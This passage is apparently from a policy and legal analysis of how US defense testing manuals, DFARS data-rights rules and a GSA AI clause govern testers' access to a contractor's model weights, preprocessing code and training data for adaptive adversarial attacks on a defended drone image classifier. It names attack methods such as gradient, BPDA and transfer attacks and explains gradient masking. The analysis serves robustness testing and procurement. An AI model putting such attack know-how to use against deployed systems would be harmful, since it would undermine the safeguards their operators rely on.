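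The testers have a good answer in paragraph 3.1.b(1) of the same document, which lists "robustness against adversarial inputs" alongside accuracy as an example of AI model performance. If the contractor also reported 74% robust accuracy, that figure is a performance result, and nobody can evaluate it properly without an attack fitted to the defense. The detail that testers should seek therefore includes whatever such an attack requires.

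This broader reading fits the text better because it uses the manual's own account of performance. It works less well when the contractor has reported no robustness figure, since testers then have no developer's result to check. They would have to rely on paragraph 3.8.a, which covers the models and data needed to evaluate "model performance" without tying this to the developer's claims. In either case, the argument mainly helps testers persuade a program office before it signs the contract, and it gives them no claim against the contractor afterward.

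### Visibility and contracting in the developmental guidebook

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook for developmental testers has a section on visibility, its term for access to information about how a model reaches its decisions. The guidebook says that the people who rely on a model, not only its developers, should be able to learn what causes its outputs and when they can trust it. One reason it gives, which matters for adversarial testing, is that a change too small for a person to notice can greatly change a model's output.

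The section describes several diagnostic methods that require very different amounts of disclosure. A saliency map shows which parts of an input most affect the output. To make one, testers estimate the slope of the output with respect to each input value, which is closely related to the gradient an attacker follows. A contractor that gives testers enough access to compute saliency maps exactly has given them most of what they need for a gradient attack. Saliency maps also share a weakness with gradient attacks. If the drone's cleaning step rounds every pixel, a map computed through it will be blank, which should make testers suspect gradient masking.

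Another method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), does not require access to the model's internals. Testers alter an input in many small ways, record the outputs, and fit a simple linear formula to the results. Two other methods measure how the model changes after someone removes or scrambles one input variable and retrains the model, so they require the training data and method. A contractor could therefore support "visibility" with anything from query access to nearly everything it has. The guidebook does not specify how much to provide, recommending whatever lets people assess the model "to the extent necessary."

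It also recommends that programs consider keeping diagnostic instruments in a system after development, despite the added weight and power. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, these might record a model's inputs, outputs and sometimes its internal behavior. For the drone, useful records would be each photograph after cleaning and the confidence score the software compared with its threshold. Testers could use these records to train an imitation of the cleaning step for a backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) attack. But the program office has to contract for the instruments, because they take space and cost the developer money.

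The guidebook says testers should persuade the program manager to contract for the information they need by explaining what each piece is worth and estimating how much longer and more expensive testing will be without it. GAO had reported that no AI-specific guidance existed for buying major systems that contain AI, and the guidebook warns that getting access to data and models under the standard procurement rules will take special care. It says contractors may regard the details of their models and development processes as intellectual property worth far more than the cost of handing them over. One suggestion is to invite bids at several levels of disclosure.

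For a defended model, testers could start their estimate from Athalye and colleagues' five-to-one ratio of rebuilding time to evaluation time. At that ratio, a two-week attack on the drone classifier would need ten more weeks if the testers had to rebuild the defense first, and probably longer without a published description. The estimate is rough, but a program manager can more easily weigh a contractor's price for the code against ten weeks of delay than against an abstract warning about gradient masking.

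### Source code and acceptance in the cyber manual

The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation*, which took effect on February 25, 2026, has firmer contract language. It applies to all of the department's systems, with no exception for generative AI. The program manager "will ensure" that contracts include cyber test requirements, among them a long list in paragraph 4.2.b. This duty also covers "other transactions," agreements made outside many of the usual procurement rules.

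The list includes government access to the contractor's facilities, test laboratories and digital twins, which are detailed software copies of a system. The contractor must support government testing and deliver system design information. The contract should also state who fixes what if the government rejects the system because of flaws found in acceptance testing. The last access provision calls for either delivery of the source code or the right to reverse engineer the software, but only "if applicable." The manual doesn't specify when this applies, so the program office and the contractor have to settle that.

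Source code would give the drone's testers the cleaning step, how the software draws its noise, and probably the threshold. It might not include the trained parameters, because developers usually store these in a separate data file. Reverse engineering rights are a weaker substitute, because the testers would have to take the software apart themselves. The manual also lists intellectual property restrictions as a consideration for this kind of test.

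The cyber manual also states that government acceptance testing "will" inform the decision to accept the product. If the product has vulnerabilities that put the mission at risk, the test team recommends either accepting it anyway or returning it to the contractor. A program manager who applied this to the drone could use a 41% white-box result in the formal acceptance decision.

It is less clear whether she can apply it. The Department of War manual's examples of what testers should examine include one row for AI, which covers poisoning of training data and parameters, model extraction, and "altered analytics and other attacks," but doesn't name evasion. The glossary describes a cyberspace threat as something that could cause harm through an information system by means such as unauthorized access or modification of information. That description fits an enemy who breaks into the drone's data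 link and changes pixels. But painting a pattern on a tank doesn't touch any information system, so the contractor could argue that cyber testing doesn't cover it. The phrase "other attacks" gives testers some room to disagree, but a contract that names evasion would avoid the argument.

Manual 5000.101 names evasion, architectures and trained parameters, but it only has testers inform the contract. Manual 5000.103 requires the program manager to write access into the contract, but its terms come from conventional software. The program manager can therefore use both, taking the list of items from 5000.101 and the contract duty from 5000.103.

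### Cooperative tests before adversarial ones

Military cyber testers already distinguish informed tests from realistic ones, and *DoD Manual 5000.99, Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) describes both. In a cooperative test, testers work openly to defeat a system's security features under conditions agreed with its owner. In an adversarial test, a team plays the enemy while a military unit uses the system on a mission, and the testers also observe whether the unit notices the attack and responds.

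Cooperative testers expect to know how the system works. The cyber manual defines a vulnerability assessment as an examination that uses all available documentation, such as system design and source code. Under Manual 5000.99, the program's test team advises the program manager on contract terms that would give access to design details and source code. Manual 5000.101 requires live fire tests of AI systems to follow the procedures in 5000.99, so testers can cite a document that mentions source code even when they are testing an AI model, although here too they only advise.

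Running a cooperative test before an adversarial one answers part of the objection that an informed test is unrealistic. The cooperative test finds weaknesses without predicting what the enemy will know, and the adversarial test then shows how those weaknesses affect a mission. The adversarial testers also start with some knowledge, since Manual 5000.99 has operational testers use known and newly discovered vulnerabilities to try to disrupt critical functions while the unit does its job. For the drone, a white-box team could find a pattern that makes the classifier label a tank as a truck. A second team could then paint the pattern on a real tank, fly the drone over it, and see whether the analyst catches the mistake.

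Cyber testers can also use a white card, which lets them skip part of an attack and assume that it succeeded. They might skip breaking into a network, for instance, to find out what an intruder could do once inside. On the drone test, they could use a white card to assume that the enemy has recovered the software from a crashed drone, instead of spending months extracting encrypted parameters to prove that a determined enemy could. Under Manual 5000.99, they must report every white card and its effect on the results, so a reader who finds the assumption far-fetched can discount the result. The card only justifies giving testers the files, and the contractor still has to supply them.

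Cooperative testing of AI is likely to take more rounds than cooperative testing of ordinary software, so a contract that gives access for one test may not be enough. When a test finds a flaw in ordinary software, the developer can often patch the faulty lines and the testers can check the fix. An attack fitted to a classifier may reveal no single faulty line, and the repair may be a new defense that testers need a new attack to test.

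### DARPA's attempt to build the missing sequence

DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, concluded in 2025 that AI testing had no equivalent of the six-phase sequence used in cyber testing. Bastian (2025) compared the two fields in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to prospective bidders. In cyber testing, testers learned the security requirements, mapped the points open to attack, looked for vulnerabilities cooperatively, and ran an adversarial developmental test. Operational testers then carried out a cooperative assessment and a final adversarial one. For AI, Bastian found only tentative versions of the first three phases, with the search for vulnerabilities done in isolation, and no version of the last three.

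Bastian attributed this to gaps in people, places, processes and technology. No organization in the department had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, which are teams that play the attacker. The department also had no proving ground for combining physical, cyber and digital attacks, no tested procedures, and no adequate tools. Three months earlier, Manual 5000.101 had required live fire testing to include evasion, a kind of test that, by DARPA's account, the department was not yet equipped to carry out well.

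The six phases came from a 2020 edition of the department's cyber test guidebook. According to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, a third edition appeared in June 2025. The developmental AI guidebook had referred readers to it for more on the vulnerabilities that AI may introduce.

SABER planned to build a model red team and test it over 24 months, first on a self-driving ground vehicle and then on a drone. Each exercise would last nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The owners of the vehicle and the drone would give the red team access and support the experiments. Like Manual 5000.101, the program concentrated on models that classify what they perceive and left generative AI aside.

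Bastian proposed to score the red team's effectiveness as

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}.$$

For the ground vehicle, $P$ is its average speed under attack divided by its normal average speed, so a stronger attack makes $P$ smaller. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so that they can be added to $P$. The weights $\theta$ sum to one. A red team gets a higher score by slowing the vehicle more, or by producing the attack faster or more cheaply. By the third experiment, the team was supposed to score 20% above its starting level.

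Disclosure would affect the score even though the formula has no term for what the red team knows. Suppose the three weights are equal and the team starts with $P=0.6$, $T=0.5$ and $C=0.4$. The weighted sum is 0.5 and $R$ is 2. If the vehicle's developer then hands over its code and this halves the preparation time, $T$ falls to 0.25, the sum falls to about 0.417, and $R$ rises to 2.4. The team has made its 20% improvement without slowing the vehicle any further. The score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also states what access the team had. It could, however, measure the value of disclosure if the same team attacked similar systems with and without the developer's files. The difference in $R$ would combine the gain in damage with the savings in time and money.

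### What an adaptive attack needs and the policies leave out

None of these provisions was written with a defended model in mind. The table compares the closest wording in the manuals with what testers need to fit an attack to a model's defenses.

| What testers need | Nearest policy wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and trained parameters | Both named in 5000.101, paragraph 4.1.c | Testers only inform the contract |
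| Training data | Required by 5000.101, paragraphs 3.7.a and 3.8.a | Paragraph 3.8.a covers only "relevant" datasets |
| Training loss, and the attack and budget used in training | "Training methodologies" in 5000.101 | The only example given is hyperparameter selections |
| Preprocessing code | Source code in 5000.103 and 5000.99 | "If applicable" in the first, advice in the second |
| Distribution of each random step | System design information in 5000.103 | No mention of deliberate randomness |
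| A way to fix the random seed | Contractor support for testing in 5000.103 | No mention of special test settings |
| Rule for combining repeated answers | System design information in 5000.103 | No mention of the rule |
| Detector's score and threshold | "Technical specifications" in 5000.101 | No definition of the term |
| Checkpoints and versions without single components | Model versioning in 5000.101 test plans | Plans must describe changes, but nobody has to supply old versions |

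Neither manual names preprocessing code, random distributions or detector thresholds, and the guidebook's sections on visibility and contracting don't either. The randomness mentioned in Manual 5000.101 is the variation in results from training the same model twice, not noise that a contractor adds on purpose. The term "hyperparameter" doesn't cover the drone's detector threshold, because the glossary limits it to settings that control learning, and the threshold operates after learning has finished.

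General wording will stay current longer than a list of the parts of today's defenses. The contract list in 5000.101 is also "not limited to" its examples, so a well-informed program office can ask for everything in the table. But an office that copies the examples into its contract will ask for architectures, trained parameters and training methods, and the contractor can deliver all three without handing over the cleaning code. The testers could then try a transfer attack from the bare classifier, but not a BPDA attack, which requires running the real cleaning step by itself.

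The exclusion of generative AI also makes it unclear whether the manual covers some image defenses. If the drone's cleaning step is a diffusion purifier, it is an image generator placed in front of an ordinary classifier. The contractor could argue that the manual covers the classifier but not the purifier, which is the part testers most need to see. The testers could reply that the manual covers the whole system because the system's job is to classify. Their argument seems better, since the manual requires them to evaluate a model together with the components around it, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

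The program manager can avoid most of these disputes if her contract describes the path a photograph takes through the system instead of listing parts of a model. The contract could require the contractor to deliver every step between the camera frame and the label the analyst sees, including any step that alters, randomizes or rejects an input, in a form that testers can run one step at a time. That wording would cover rounding, a diffusion purifier, or a cleaning method known only to the contractor.

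## What rights the government has in a contractor's models, code and training data

A contract that traces each photograph's path through the drone software establishes what the contractor must hand over, while the government's license determines what the testers may do with the code once they have it. A license permits the use of a copy but doesn't oblige anyone to supply one. If the drone contract never lists the cleaning code as a deliverable, the testers would have no copy of it to attack, even if the government held the broadest license in the regulations. Once the contractor has delivered custom code, calling it "proprietary" rarely stops government employees from testing it, because even the narrowest standard license lets them use it.

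### Where the rules come from

The rules on delivery and licenses are in Part 227 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds to the US government-wide purchasing rules. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* replaced the text of Part 227 on February 1, 2026. The wording may change again. The law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* explains that the department first orders contracting officers to use new text, then makes it permanent through formal rulemaking with public comment.

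The 2026 text merges the older clauses for technical data (252.227-7013) and software (252.227-7014) into a single clause, 252.227-7989. Contracts signed earlier generally keep the old clauses. A sample marking in the new clause mistakenly cites 252.227-7014.

Part 227 implements several statutes in Title 10 of the US Code. Sections 3771 to 3775 cover rights in technical data, and sections 3781 to 3786 cover how the government challenges a contractor's restrictions. Congress wrote both sets for technical data, but the department treats software much the same way under its own regulation.

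### Getting the item delivered

The contracting officer, who signs for the government, must make sure the contract states which data and software the contractor has to deliver, when they are due, and how each item will be judged acceptable. Where practicable, each item gets its own line and price. DoD Manual 5010.12, on acquiring technical data, covers how program offices draw up these requirements.

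For the drone, one line might call for the source code of that whole path, in a form that runs on a government computer. The last condition is worth stating because, as *AutoAdvExBench* found, source code often fails to run. If the contract makes that condition an acceptance requirement, the contracting officer must refuse code that doesn't run and require a correction, a replacement or a lower price. The government can also withhold up to 10% of the contract price for late or deficient technical data, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention software, so it may not apply to the cleaning code.

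A program office can follow the rules on choosing deliverables and still overlook what testers need. DoD's *Technical Data and Associated Rights*, which the 2026 regulation replaced, has data managers consider the contractor's economic interests, storage costs, repairs, spare parts and future purchases, but doesn't mention testing. The 2026 regulation drops the passage, so it gives data managers even less direction.

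If the program office does forget, a deferred ordering clause may still let it obtain the material. The government can order any technical data or software generated under the contract during the work and for three years after it accepts the last item other than data or software. It pays only for converting, copying and delivering the material. If the government accepted the last drone in June 2028, it could order the training logs until June 2031. For material from a subcontractor, the three years run from the contractor's acceptance of that subcontractor's last delivery, so the deadline may come earlier.

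The deferred ordering clause applies only if the contracting officer puts it in the contract, which the Department of War prescribes when a need for the data is possible but not yet firm. It covers only what is "generated" under that contract, meaning first created in performing it. If the contractor wrote its cleaning step two years before it won the drone work, the government can't use the clause to order it.

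### Technical data, software and what fits neither

Part 227 divides most of what a contractor delivers into two categories, technical data and computer software. Technical data is recorded information of a scientific or technical nature, including software manuals but not software itself. Computer software includes programs, source code, design details, algorithms, formulae and related material that would let someone recreate the program. Computer software does not include computer databases, which are collections of data in a form a computer can process.

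The drone's cleaning code is plainly software. The classifier's trained parameters, or weights, are harder to categorize. They are millions of numbers in a file that contains no instructions, so the file doesn't look like a program. But the program can't label anything without the file, and someone recreating the classifier would need it, so it resembles the "related material" in the software definition. It also resembles a database, because it is a collection of data that a computer can process. A database isn't software, but it can be technical data if its contents are technical enough.

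National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), an article by the law firm Bradley, concludes that the two categories apply to model weights with difficulty and sometimes not at all. The article discusses the older clauses, but the new one keeps the same two categories. The choice between them affects what testers may do:

| If the weights count as | Custom model, privately funded | Commercial model |
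|---|---|---|
| Software | Use on one computer at a time | Whatever the vendor's ordinary license allows |
| Technical data | Use anywhere inside the government | Use inside the government |
| Neither | Whatever the contract provides | Whatever the contract provides |

Training data raises a similar problem. A set of labeled photographs is a database, so it isn't software. It is technical data if a photograph labeled "truck" counts as information of a technical nature, and lawyers could argue either side of that. The contractor may also have licensed the photographs from another company on terms that forbid passing them on.

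A training recipe could count as software, because it includes algorithms and processes that would let someone recreate the model. It could also count as detailed process data, a kind of technical data that describes the steps and conditions a manufacturer uses to make something. The government gets unlimited rights in technical data needed for "training purposes," but this almost certainly means training people, and the provision excludes detailed process data anyway. Part of the recipe may never have been written down. If the engineers chose the number of training rounds by feel and didn't record why, there is no record of their reasoning for the government to get rights in.

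The program office can avoid most of this by naming the weights, training data and training recipe in the contract and stating what testers may do with each, regardless of its legal category.

### The four standard licenses

For custom work, as opposed to commercial products, the government normally gets one of four licenses:

| License | Usual funding | What government testers may do | Who else may have it |
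|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Government only | Anything | Anyone |
| Government purpose rights | Government and contractor | Anything inside the government | Outsiders doing government work under a nondisclosure duty; usually anyone after five years |
| Limited rights (technical data) | Contractor only | Use, copy and modify it inside the government | Few outsiders without the contractor's permission |
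| Restricted rights (software) | Contractor only | Run it on one computer at a time, modify it, make backup copies | Few outsiders without the contractor's permission |

The main exception in the last two rows is for covered government support contractors, outside firms that advise the government on a program.

Government employees can attack a delivered model under any of the four kinds of rights. Restricted rights even let them modify the software, so they could hold the drone's random seed constant or replace the slope of the rounding step in a BPDA attack. They can probably decompile it too, since the Department of War limits what outside recipients may do with software that the government has decompiled.

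The limit of one computer at a time could be a serious obstacle. Suppose the testers attack 1,000 photographs for 500 rounds each and average over 40 random draws per round, which requires 20 million gradient computations. At 100 per second, one computer finishes in a little over two days. If the cleaning step is a diffusion purifier and the rate drops to one per second, the same attack takes about 231 days, or 12 days on twenty computers. The contract can permit twenty computers if someone raises the need before signing.

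The government also gets unlimited rights in a few things regardless of who paid for the product. One is form, fit and function data, which describes what a component does well enough for a buyer to find a substitute. For the cleaning step, this might include the sizes of the input and output images. Sitawarin and colleagues' results suggest that knowing these sizes could help testers a lot, although it might not reveal which pixels the step keeps. Unlimited rights also cover any software manual the contractor must deliver, which may explain how to set the confidence threshold.

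The exception for test data is probably the most useful one for testers. If the contract requires the contractor to carry out a study or test, the government has unlimited rights in the resulting data. A program manager could therefore require the contractor to attack its own cleaning step and deliver the results, then share them freely even if the code stayed under restricted rights.

### Who paid for what

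Which license applies generally depends on who paid for development, and the government is supposed to apply this test to the smallest practical piece, which for software might be a single subroutine. The drone program can therefore contain a privately funded rounding function inside a government-funded module, each under a different license.

"Private expense" includes research that a company charges to overhead, even when the company spreads that overhead across government contracts and so recovers part of it from the government. It doesn't include spending beyond the price of a fixed-price contract. If the contractor agreed to build the detector for $2 million and spent $3 million, the extra $1 million doesn't change the funding from government to mixed.

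The date when development ended can also matter. A program counts as developed once someone has run it and tested it enough to show reasonable specialists that it should perform its intended purpose. Suppose the contractor wrote the cleaning step with its own money but had tested it only against static attacks when the government contract began. The contract then paid for more testing and repairs. The government could argue that the step was meant to resist attack, that nobody had yet shown it could, and that the development funding was therefore mixed. The contractor would reply that its tests were normal for the time. The contractor's position seems stronger if the step then went into the drone unchanged than if the government paid to redesign it.

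### Commercial software, small businesses and other transactions

Testers are in a weaker position when the product is commercial. Under section 227.7202, the government takes commercial software under the license the vendor customarily offers to the public, as long as that license is lawful and meets users' needs, and no standard clause adds rights to it. The government can offer to negotiate for more, but it can't require the vendor to provide technical information that its other customers don't get, except for documentation of changes made at government expense.

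A contractor has some room to claim that its software is commercial. Software can qualify if the vendor has merely offered it to the public, and it stays commercial after a minor modification that doesn't significantly alter its nongovernmental function. The drone's contractor might argue that its classifier is a commercial image-recognition product with some extra training. If the argument succeeded, the testers would lose the standard license for custom software and have only the rights the vendor normally grants.

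When a small business develops technical data or software under the Small Business Innovation Research or Small Business Technology Transfer program, the government normally gets only limited rights in the data and restricted rights in the software for 20 years from the award, even if it pays the whole cost. After that, it gets government purpose rights. The parties may negotiate broader rights only after the award, and the government can't make the award depend on the business agreeing to them.

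Government testers can still use delivered code under these terms. Taking apart a prototype, the cyber test manual's alternative to source code, is riskier because the Small Business Administration's policy calls for special care over reverse engineering.

Part 227 doesn't automatically govern other transaction agreements. The parties can negotiate almost any terms, so the program manager could ask for the weights, the cleaning code and permission to run them on a cluster. But if she overlooks something, no standard license covers it. The small-business protections may still apply when an agreement continues earlier work under one of those programs.

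### A classifier with three sources of funding

Suppose the drone classifier has three parts. The contractor wrote the cleaning step with its own money before the contract. It licensed the base model, an ordinary commercial image classifier, from another company. The government then paid the contractor to adversarially train the base model, which produced a new set of weights.

| Part | License if delivered | What government testers may do | If the contract doesn't require delivery |
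|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning step | Restricted rights | Run it on one computer at a time, alter it, test each step separately | They have no claim to it |
| Code, settings and logs from the adversarial training | Unlimited rights | Use them freely and share them with anyone | The government can order them later if the contract has the deferred ordering clause |
| Commercial base model | The vendor's ordinary license | Only what that license allows | They can get only what other customers get |
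| Weights after adversarial training | Disputed | Depends on the outcome | Deferred ordering may apply, because the contractor created them under the contract |

The last row causes the most trouble. Write the base model's weights as $W_0$ and the change made by the adversarial training as $\Delta$, so that the finished weights are

$$W=W_0+\Delta.$$

The vendor paid for the original weights, $W_0$, and the government paid for the change that further training made to them, $\Delta$. Some training methods store $\Delta$ in a small separate file, called an adapter, and $W_0$ and the adapter can then have separate licenses. But if the training altered every weight, the finished model, $W$, is a single file that combines both contributions, and neither is much use without the other. Anyone who received $W$ would have something close to the vendor's product.

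The government could claim unlimited rights in $W$ on the grounds that its money produced it. The contractor could claim that $W$ is commercial software with a minor modification. If $W$ were instead treated as a product of mixed funding, the government would get government purpose rights. National Law Review warns contractors that the government may claim unlimited rights even when the base model was entirely commercial, and that the regulations give no clear answer. Government purpose rights seem the most natural result for a single file that both sides paid for, but this is a guess about how a board or court would rule.

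If the testers are government employees, unlimited rights and government purpose rights serve them equally well, since both allow any use inside the government. A commercial license would be worse for them, because the vendor may forbid reverse engineering or offer the model only through a remote service.

The example also shows why a program office shouldn't judge its position by its broadest license. The government could have unlimited rights in the training code, including the attack and budget the contractor used, and still be unable to compute the model's gradients because it doesn't have the weights.

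### Assertions and markings

A company that wants to restrict the government's rights in custom software or data must submit a list of its proprietary assertions before it wins the contract. The list gives each item, the reason for the restriction, the license the company thinks applies, and who is claiming the restriction. A bidder that leaves out the list gets a chance to supply it, but can't win the contract without it.

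Contracting officers are supposed to settle doubts about the list before award. They can't reject a bidder just for restricting the government's rights in a privately developed product, but they can consider how the restrictions would affect the government when they compare bids. The older rules also said that the government could not discourage such bids. The 2026 text omits the word "discourage", which may give program managers slightly more freedom to reward openness.

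After award, a contractor can add assertions only because of new information or an inadvertent omission that would not have changed who won. If the drone's contractor won partly because it listed no restrictions on its detector, it would have trouble claiming a year later that the detector's threshold was proprietary.

The contractor must mark each restricted item it delivers with one of the exact legends in the clause. A marking of its own, such as "Company Secret", doesn't conform, and the government can remove it if the contractor doesn't fix it within 60 days of being told. If an item has no marking, the government is presumed to have unlimited rights in it. The contractor has six months to ask to correct the omission, and the government isn't liable for anything it released in the meantime.

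An assertion limits how the government may use and share the cleaning code, but the contractor must still deliver any item it agreed to deliver. If it refuses to hand over code that the contract lists, it has missed a delivery.

### How long a challenge takes

The government doesn't have to accept a contractor's assertion. The contracting officer can request records showing who paid for development, and can issue a formal challenge if there are reasonable grounds to doubt the claim. The government's need for broader rights isn't a reasonable ground. For technical data, after requesting records, the contracting officer also considers whether the restriction would make it impracticable to buy the item competitively later. The rules are designed around competition between suppliers and don't take a test team's difficulties into account.

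The Department of War's deadlines add up as follows:

| Step | Time allowed | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor answers the challenge | 60 days | 60 |
| The contracting officer decides | 60 days after the answer | 120 |
| The contractor appeals, sues or gives notice that it will sue, while the government keeps honoring the restriction | 90 days after the decision | 210 |
| After giving notice, the contractor files suit | One year after the decision | 485 |
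| A board or court rules | No fixed limit | Unknown |

A challenge that the government wins without an appeal takes about seven months if both sides use all the time they're allowed. If there is a lawsuit, 16 months can pass before the case begins. Either side's first deadline can also be extended. The agency head can release the material sooner in urgent circumstances, but can't delegate that decision.

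A company's claims over technical data are harder for the government to challenge when the product is commercial. The government must presume that the company paid for all the development, and must produce evidence to the contrary even if the company never replies to the challenge.

The government usually has six years from final payment or delivery, whichever is later, to challenge a license restriction. A six-week attack on the drone classifier would be over long before the first decision, but in-house testers seldom need to win a challenge. If the cleaning code has been delivered, they can use it under the restricted license during the dispute. A successful challenge would change the government's license, but it would not get them code that hasn't been delivered.

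### Why contractors resist

Contractors have good commercial reasons to be careful. A trade secret is valuable only while it stays secret, and an unmarked file can lose its protection. Competitors are a particular concern because government purpose rights let the department give them the code for use on other government contracts, and after the usual five years they could use it commercially too. The contractor also agrees that if an outside recipient misuses marked material, it will seek compensation only from that recipient, so it can't recover from the government even if the recipient has no money.

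National Law Review describes data rights as potentially existential for companies that reuse models or training pipelines across customers. A firm might, for example, sell the same defended classifier, with slightly different training, to an airport, a mining company and the Army. If the Army pays for improvements to the shared model, the company may have trouble showing where its private investment ends. It could keep separate copies and accounts for each customer, but it would then lose some of the savings from reuse.

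The base model's vendor may have the most to lose, and it may also have the least say because it has no contract with the government. The rules give subcontractors some protection. The main contractor can't use the award of work as leverage to obtain rights in their software, and subcontractors can deliver restricted items directly to the government. The base model's vendor could therefore give its weights to the test office without showing them to the drone's contractor.

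These are strong reasons to refuse unlimited rights, but weaker reasons to refuse a restricted license that lets a few government employees see the code. The remaining risk is that the test office leaks the code, and a contractor can reasonably ask to be paid for that risk. The contract should price each deliverable separately so that the program manager can see how much the code would cost.

### The Army's AI bill of materials

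In 2023, Army acquisition officials floated an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a model, based on the component lists that some buyers already request for ordinary software. The Army would have used it to look for security risks such as tampered data. The officials said they didn't want to reverse engineer anyone's product. Companies objected that the list would expose their intellectual property, and in 2024 the Army turned to a shorter summary of basic facts about an algorithm and its intended use, which officials compared to a baseball card.

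The full list that the Army gave up would have been useful to adversarial testers, but it would have provided much less than a white-box test requires. If an entry named the drone's base model, testers could look for a public copy and build transfer attacks on it. If an entry showed that the software compresses images, they would know which stand-in to try for that step. The list would not include the weights or runnable code, and a summary card may not mention the cleaning step.

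### GSA's clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, initially demanded broader rights. Its first draft of a standard AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government run automated assessments of a deployed system at any time, using its own benchmarks. The vendor would have had to supply the tools for these assessments, and the government could have kept its test methods secret. On request, the vendor would also have had to provide existing documentation, under confidentiality protections, on matters including the system's decision-making logic and "operational parameters."

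The draft directly addressed the question about tuned weights that Part 227 leaves open. The government would own custom developments, including changes to a model from training or fine-tuning under the contract, and the vendor would keep the base model. However, the draft didn't explain how to divide a single file that contains both.

This draft offered testers of a language model much of what they need. The benchmark right would have allowed many attempts, at least by automated means, and the documentation might have supplied some knowledge of the defense. The documentation would not have supported a gradient attack, because the vendor only had to produce documents it already had.

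*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) dates the first draft of the clause to March 6 and a revised one to June 17. GSA attributed the changes to comments on the first version, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision dropped a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and added a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties. A vendor could then withhold the workings of a prompt-injection filter, the information an adaptive attacker would most want, by calling them a trade secret.

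The Professional Services Council (PSC), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license and the protection of contractors' ownership. But PSC (2026) asked GSA to narrow the terms on data and intellectual property further, and objected to duties that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could not practically meet.

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it broadens the definition of a contractor's "Background Data" to include proprietary content and other intellectual property that existed before the contract or that the contractor developed independently of it. The clause also defines a "Fully Open Model" as one whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets are all public. An adaptive attacker would want roughly the same items. GSA uses the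 definition to relax some of the duties that contractors must pass on to subcontractors, but the definition doesn't require anyone to open a closed model.

The clause covers language models, so it wouldn't apply to the drone's image classifier. It could still matter to a military buyer, because Part 227 doesn't govern software that the department buys through GSA's schedule contracts, a catalog of prearranged deals. If a defense program orders a chatbot from the catalog, its testers' rights may depend on GSA's wording.

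In section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also ordered the Defense Department to write an AI security framework that addresses adversarial attacks, and then to amend the DFARS so that contractors must follow it. The department could use that amendment to require contractors to give testers a defense's internals. This may take a while. A similar cybersecurity program, which began with a 2020 authorization act, took years to reach contracts, according to National Law Review.

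## When the contractor tests its own defense

A program office that has no right to a defense's code can require the contractor to attack the defense and report the results. The contractor can start right away because it has the trained parameters, the cleaning code and computers already set up to run them. For many defended models, the contractor's report is probably the only detailed evidence of robustness the testers will see.

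Department policy encourages government testers to use the contractor's test results. The department's December 2024 test policy requires officials to use all relevant information in their operational and live fire assessments. In the *Director's Introduction*, written in early 2025, the acting Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) writes that testing usually starts with the contractor, then passes to developmental testers and finally to operational testers. The acting Director argues that early tests find problems while they are still cheap to fix, and that dedicated operational tests alone can't adequately cover software and AI models.

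### What the impartiality rules cover

Under Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon program must complete initial operational testing before it can move beyond its first, limited production run, and nobody who works for the system's contractor may help conduct that testing. The law makes an exception to the extent that the Secretary of Defense plans for the contractor's staff to help operate, maintain or support the system in combat. If the drone's contractor will send engineers into the field to retrain the classifier, they could perhaps do the same job during the test.

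A contractor that helped develop a system also may not help set the criteria for collecting data and judging performance in the operational test. So the drone's contractor couldn't choose the limit on pixel changes or decide whether "unsure" counts as a correct answer. The Director can't hire advisers who worked on the system either, unless he or she waives the rule by finding in writing that they will be impartial. The department's inspector general reviews each waiver.

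The government-wide purchasing rules on organizational conflicts of interest apply more broadly. They have long required safeguards for objectivity when a contracting officer hires a company to evaluate its own products, although the current overhaul of the rules may change the wording. They cover whom the government hires as an evaluator, so they don't stop a contractor from testing its own product while developing it.

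The rules leave out a lot of testing. The ban on contractor staff doesn't apply to programs too small to count as major, or to the contractor's in-house tests, developmental tests, or acceptance tests that aren't part of the required operational test. Scanlon points out that the department's fast "middle tier" track falls outside DOT&E's formal mandate. A drone bought that way could reach the field with the contractor's own figures as the main evidence of its robustness.

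For a major program, the contractor's data can inform the government's assessment but can't replace the operational test. Under the statute, an assessment that rests entirely on computer modeling, simulation or program documents doesn't count as an operational test. That exclusion arguably covers an attack on stored photographs.

### How an honest test can go wrong

A contractor can test its defense in good faith and still report a score that is far too high. Suppose its attack changes each pixel by at most 1/255 per step and stops after seven steps. If the budget is 8/255, the attack cannot use all of it. If the defense masks its gradients, running the attack longer may not help.

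Contractors' development process can also favor designs that disrupt the attack used to test them. For example, the drone's contractor might try twenty versions of its cleaning step against the same attack with the same settings. If nineteen score between 38% and 45%, and one scores 80% because its rounding happens to stall the attack, the contractor will naturally ship that one. This isn't cheating, but the chosen version's score is the least reliable of the twenty.

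Bugs are another cause, and a contractor can inherit them from standard tools. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, examined a common gradient attack in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. All four returned the last image the attack had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model, so some successful attacks were recorded as failures. Designers can make such mistakes even when they know their defense thoroughly, as Tramèr and colleagues had already shown by breaking thirteen defenses.

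### Sabre

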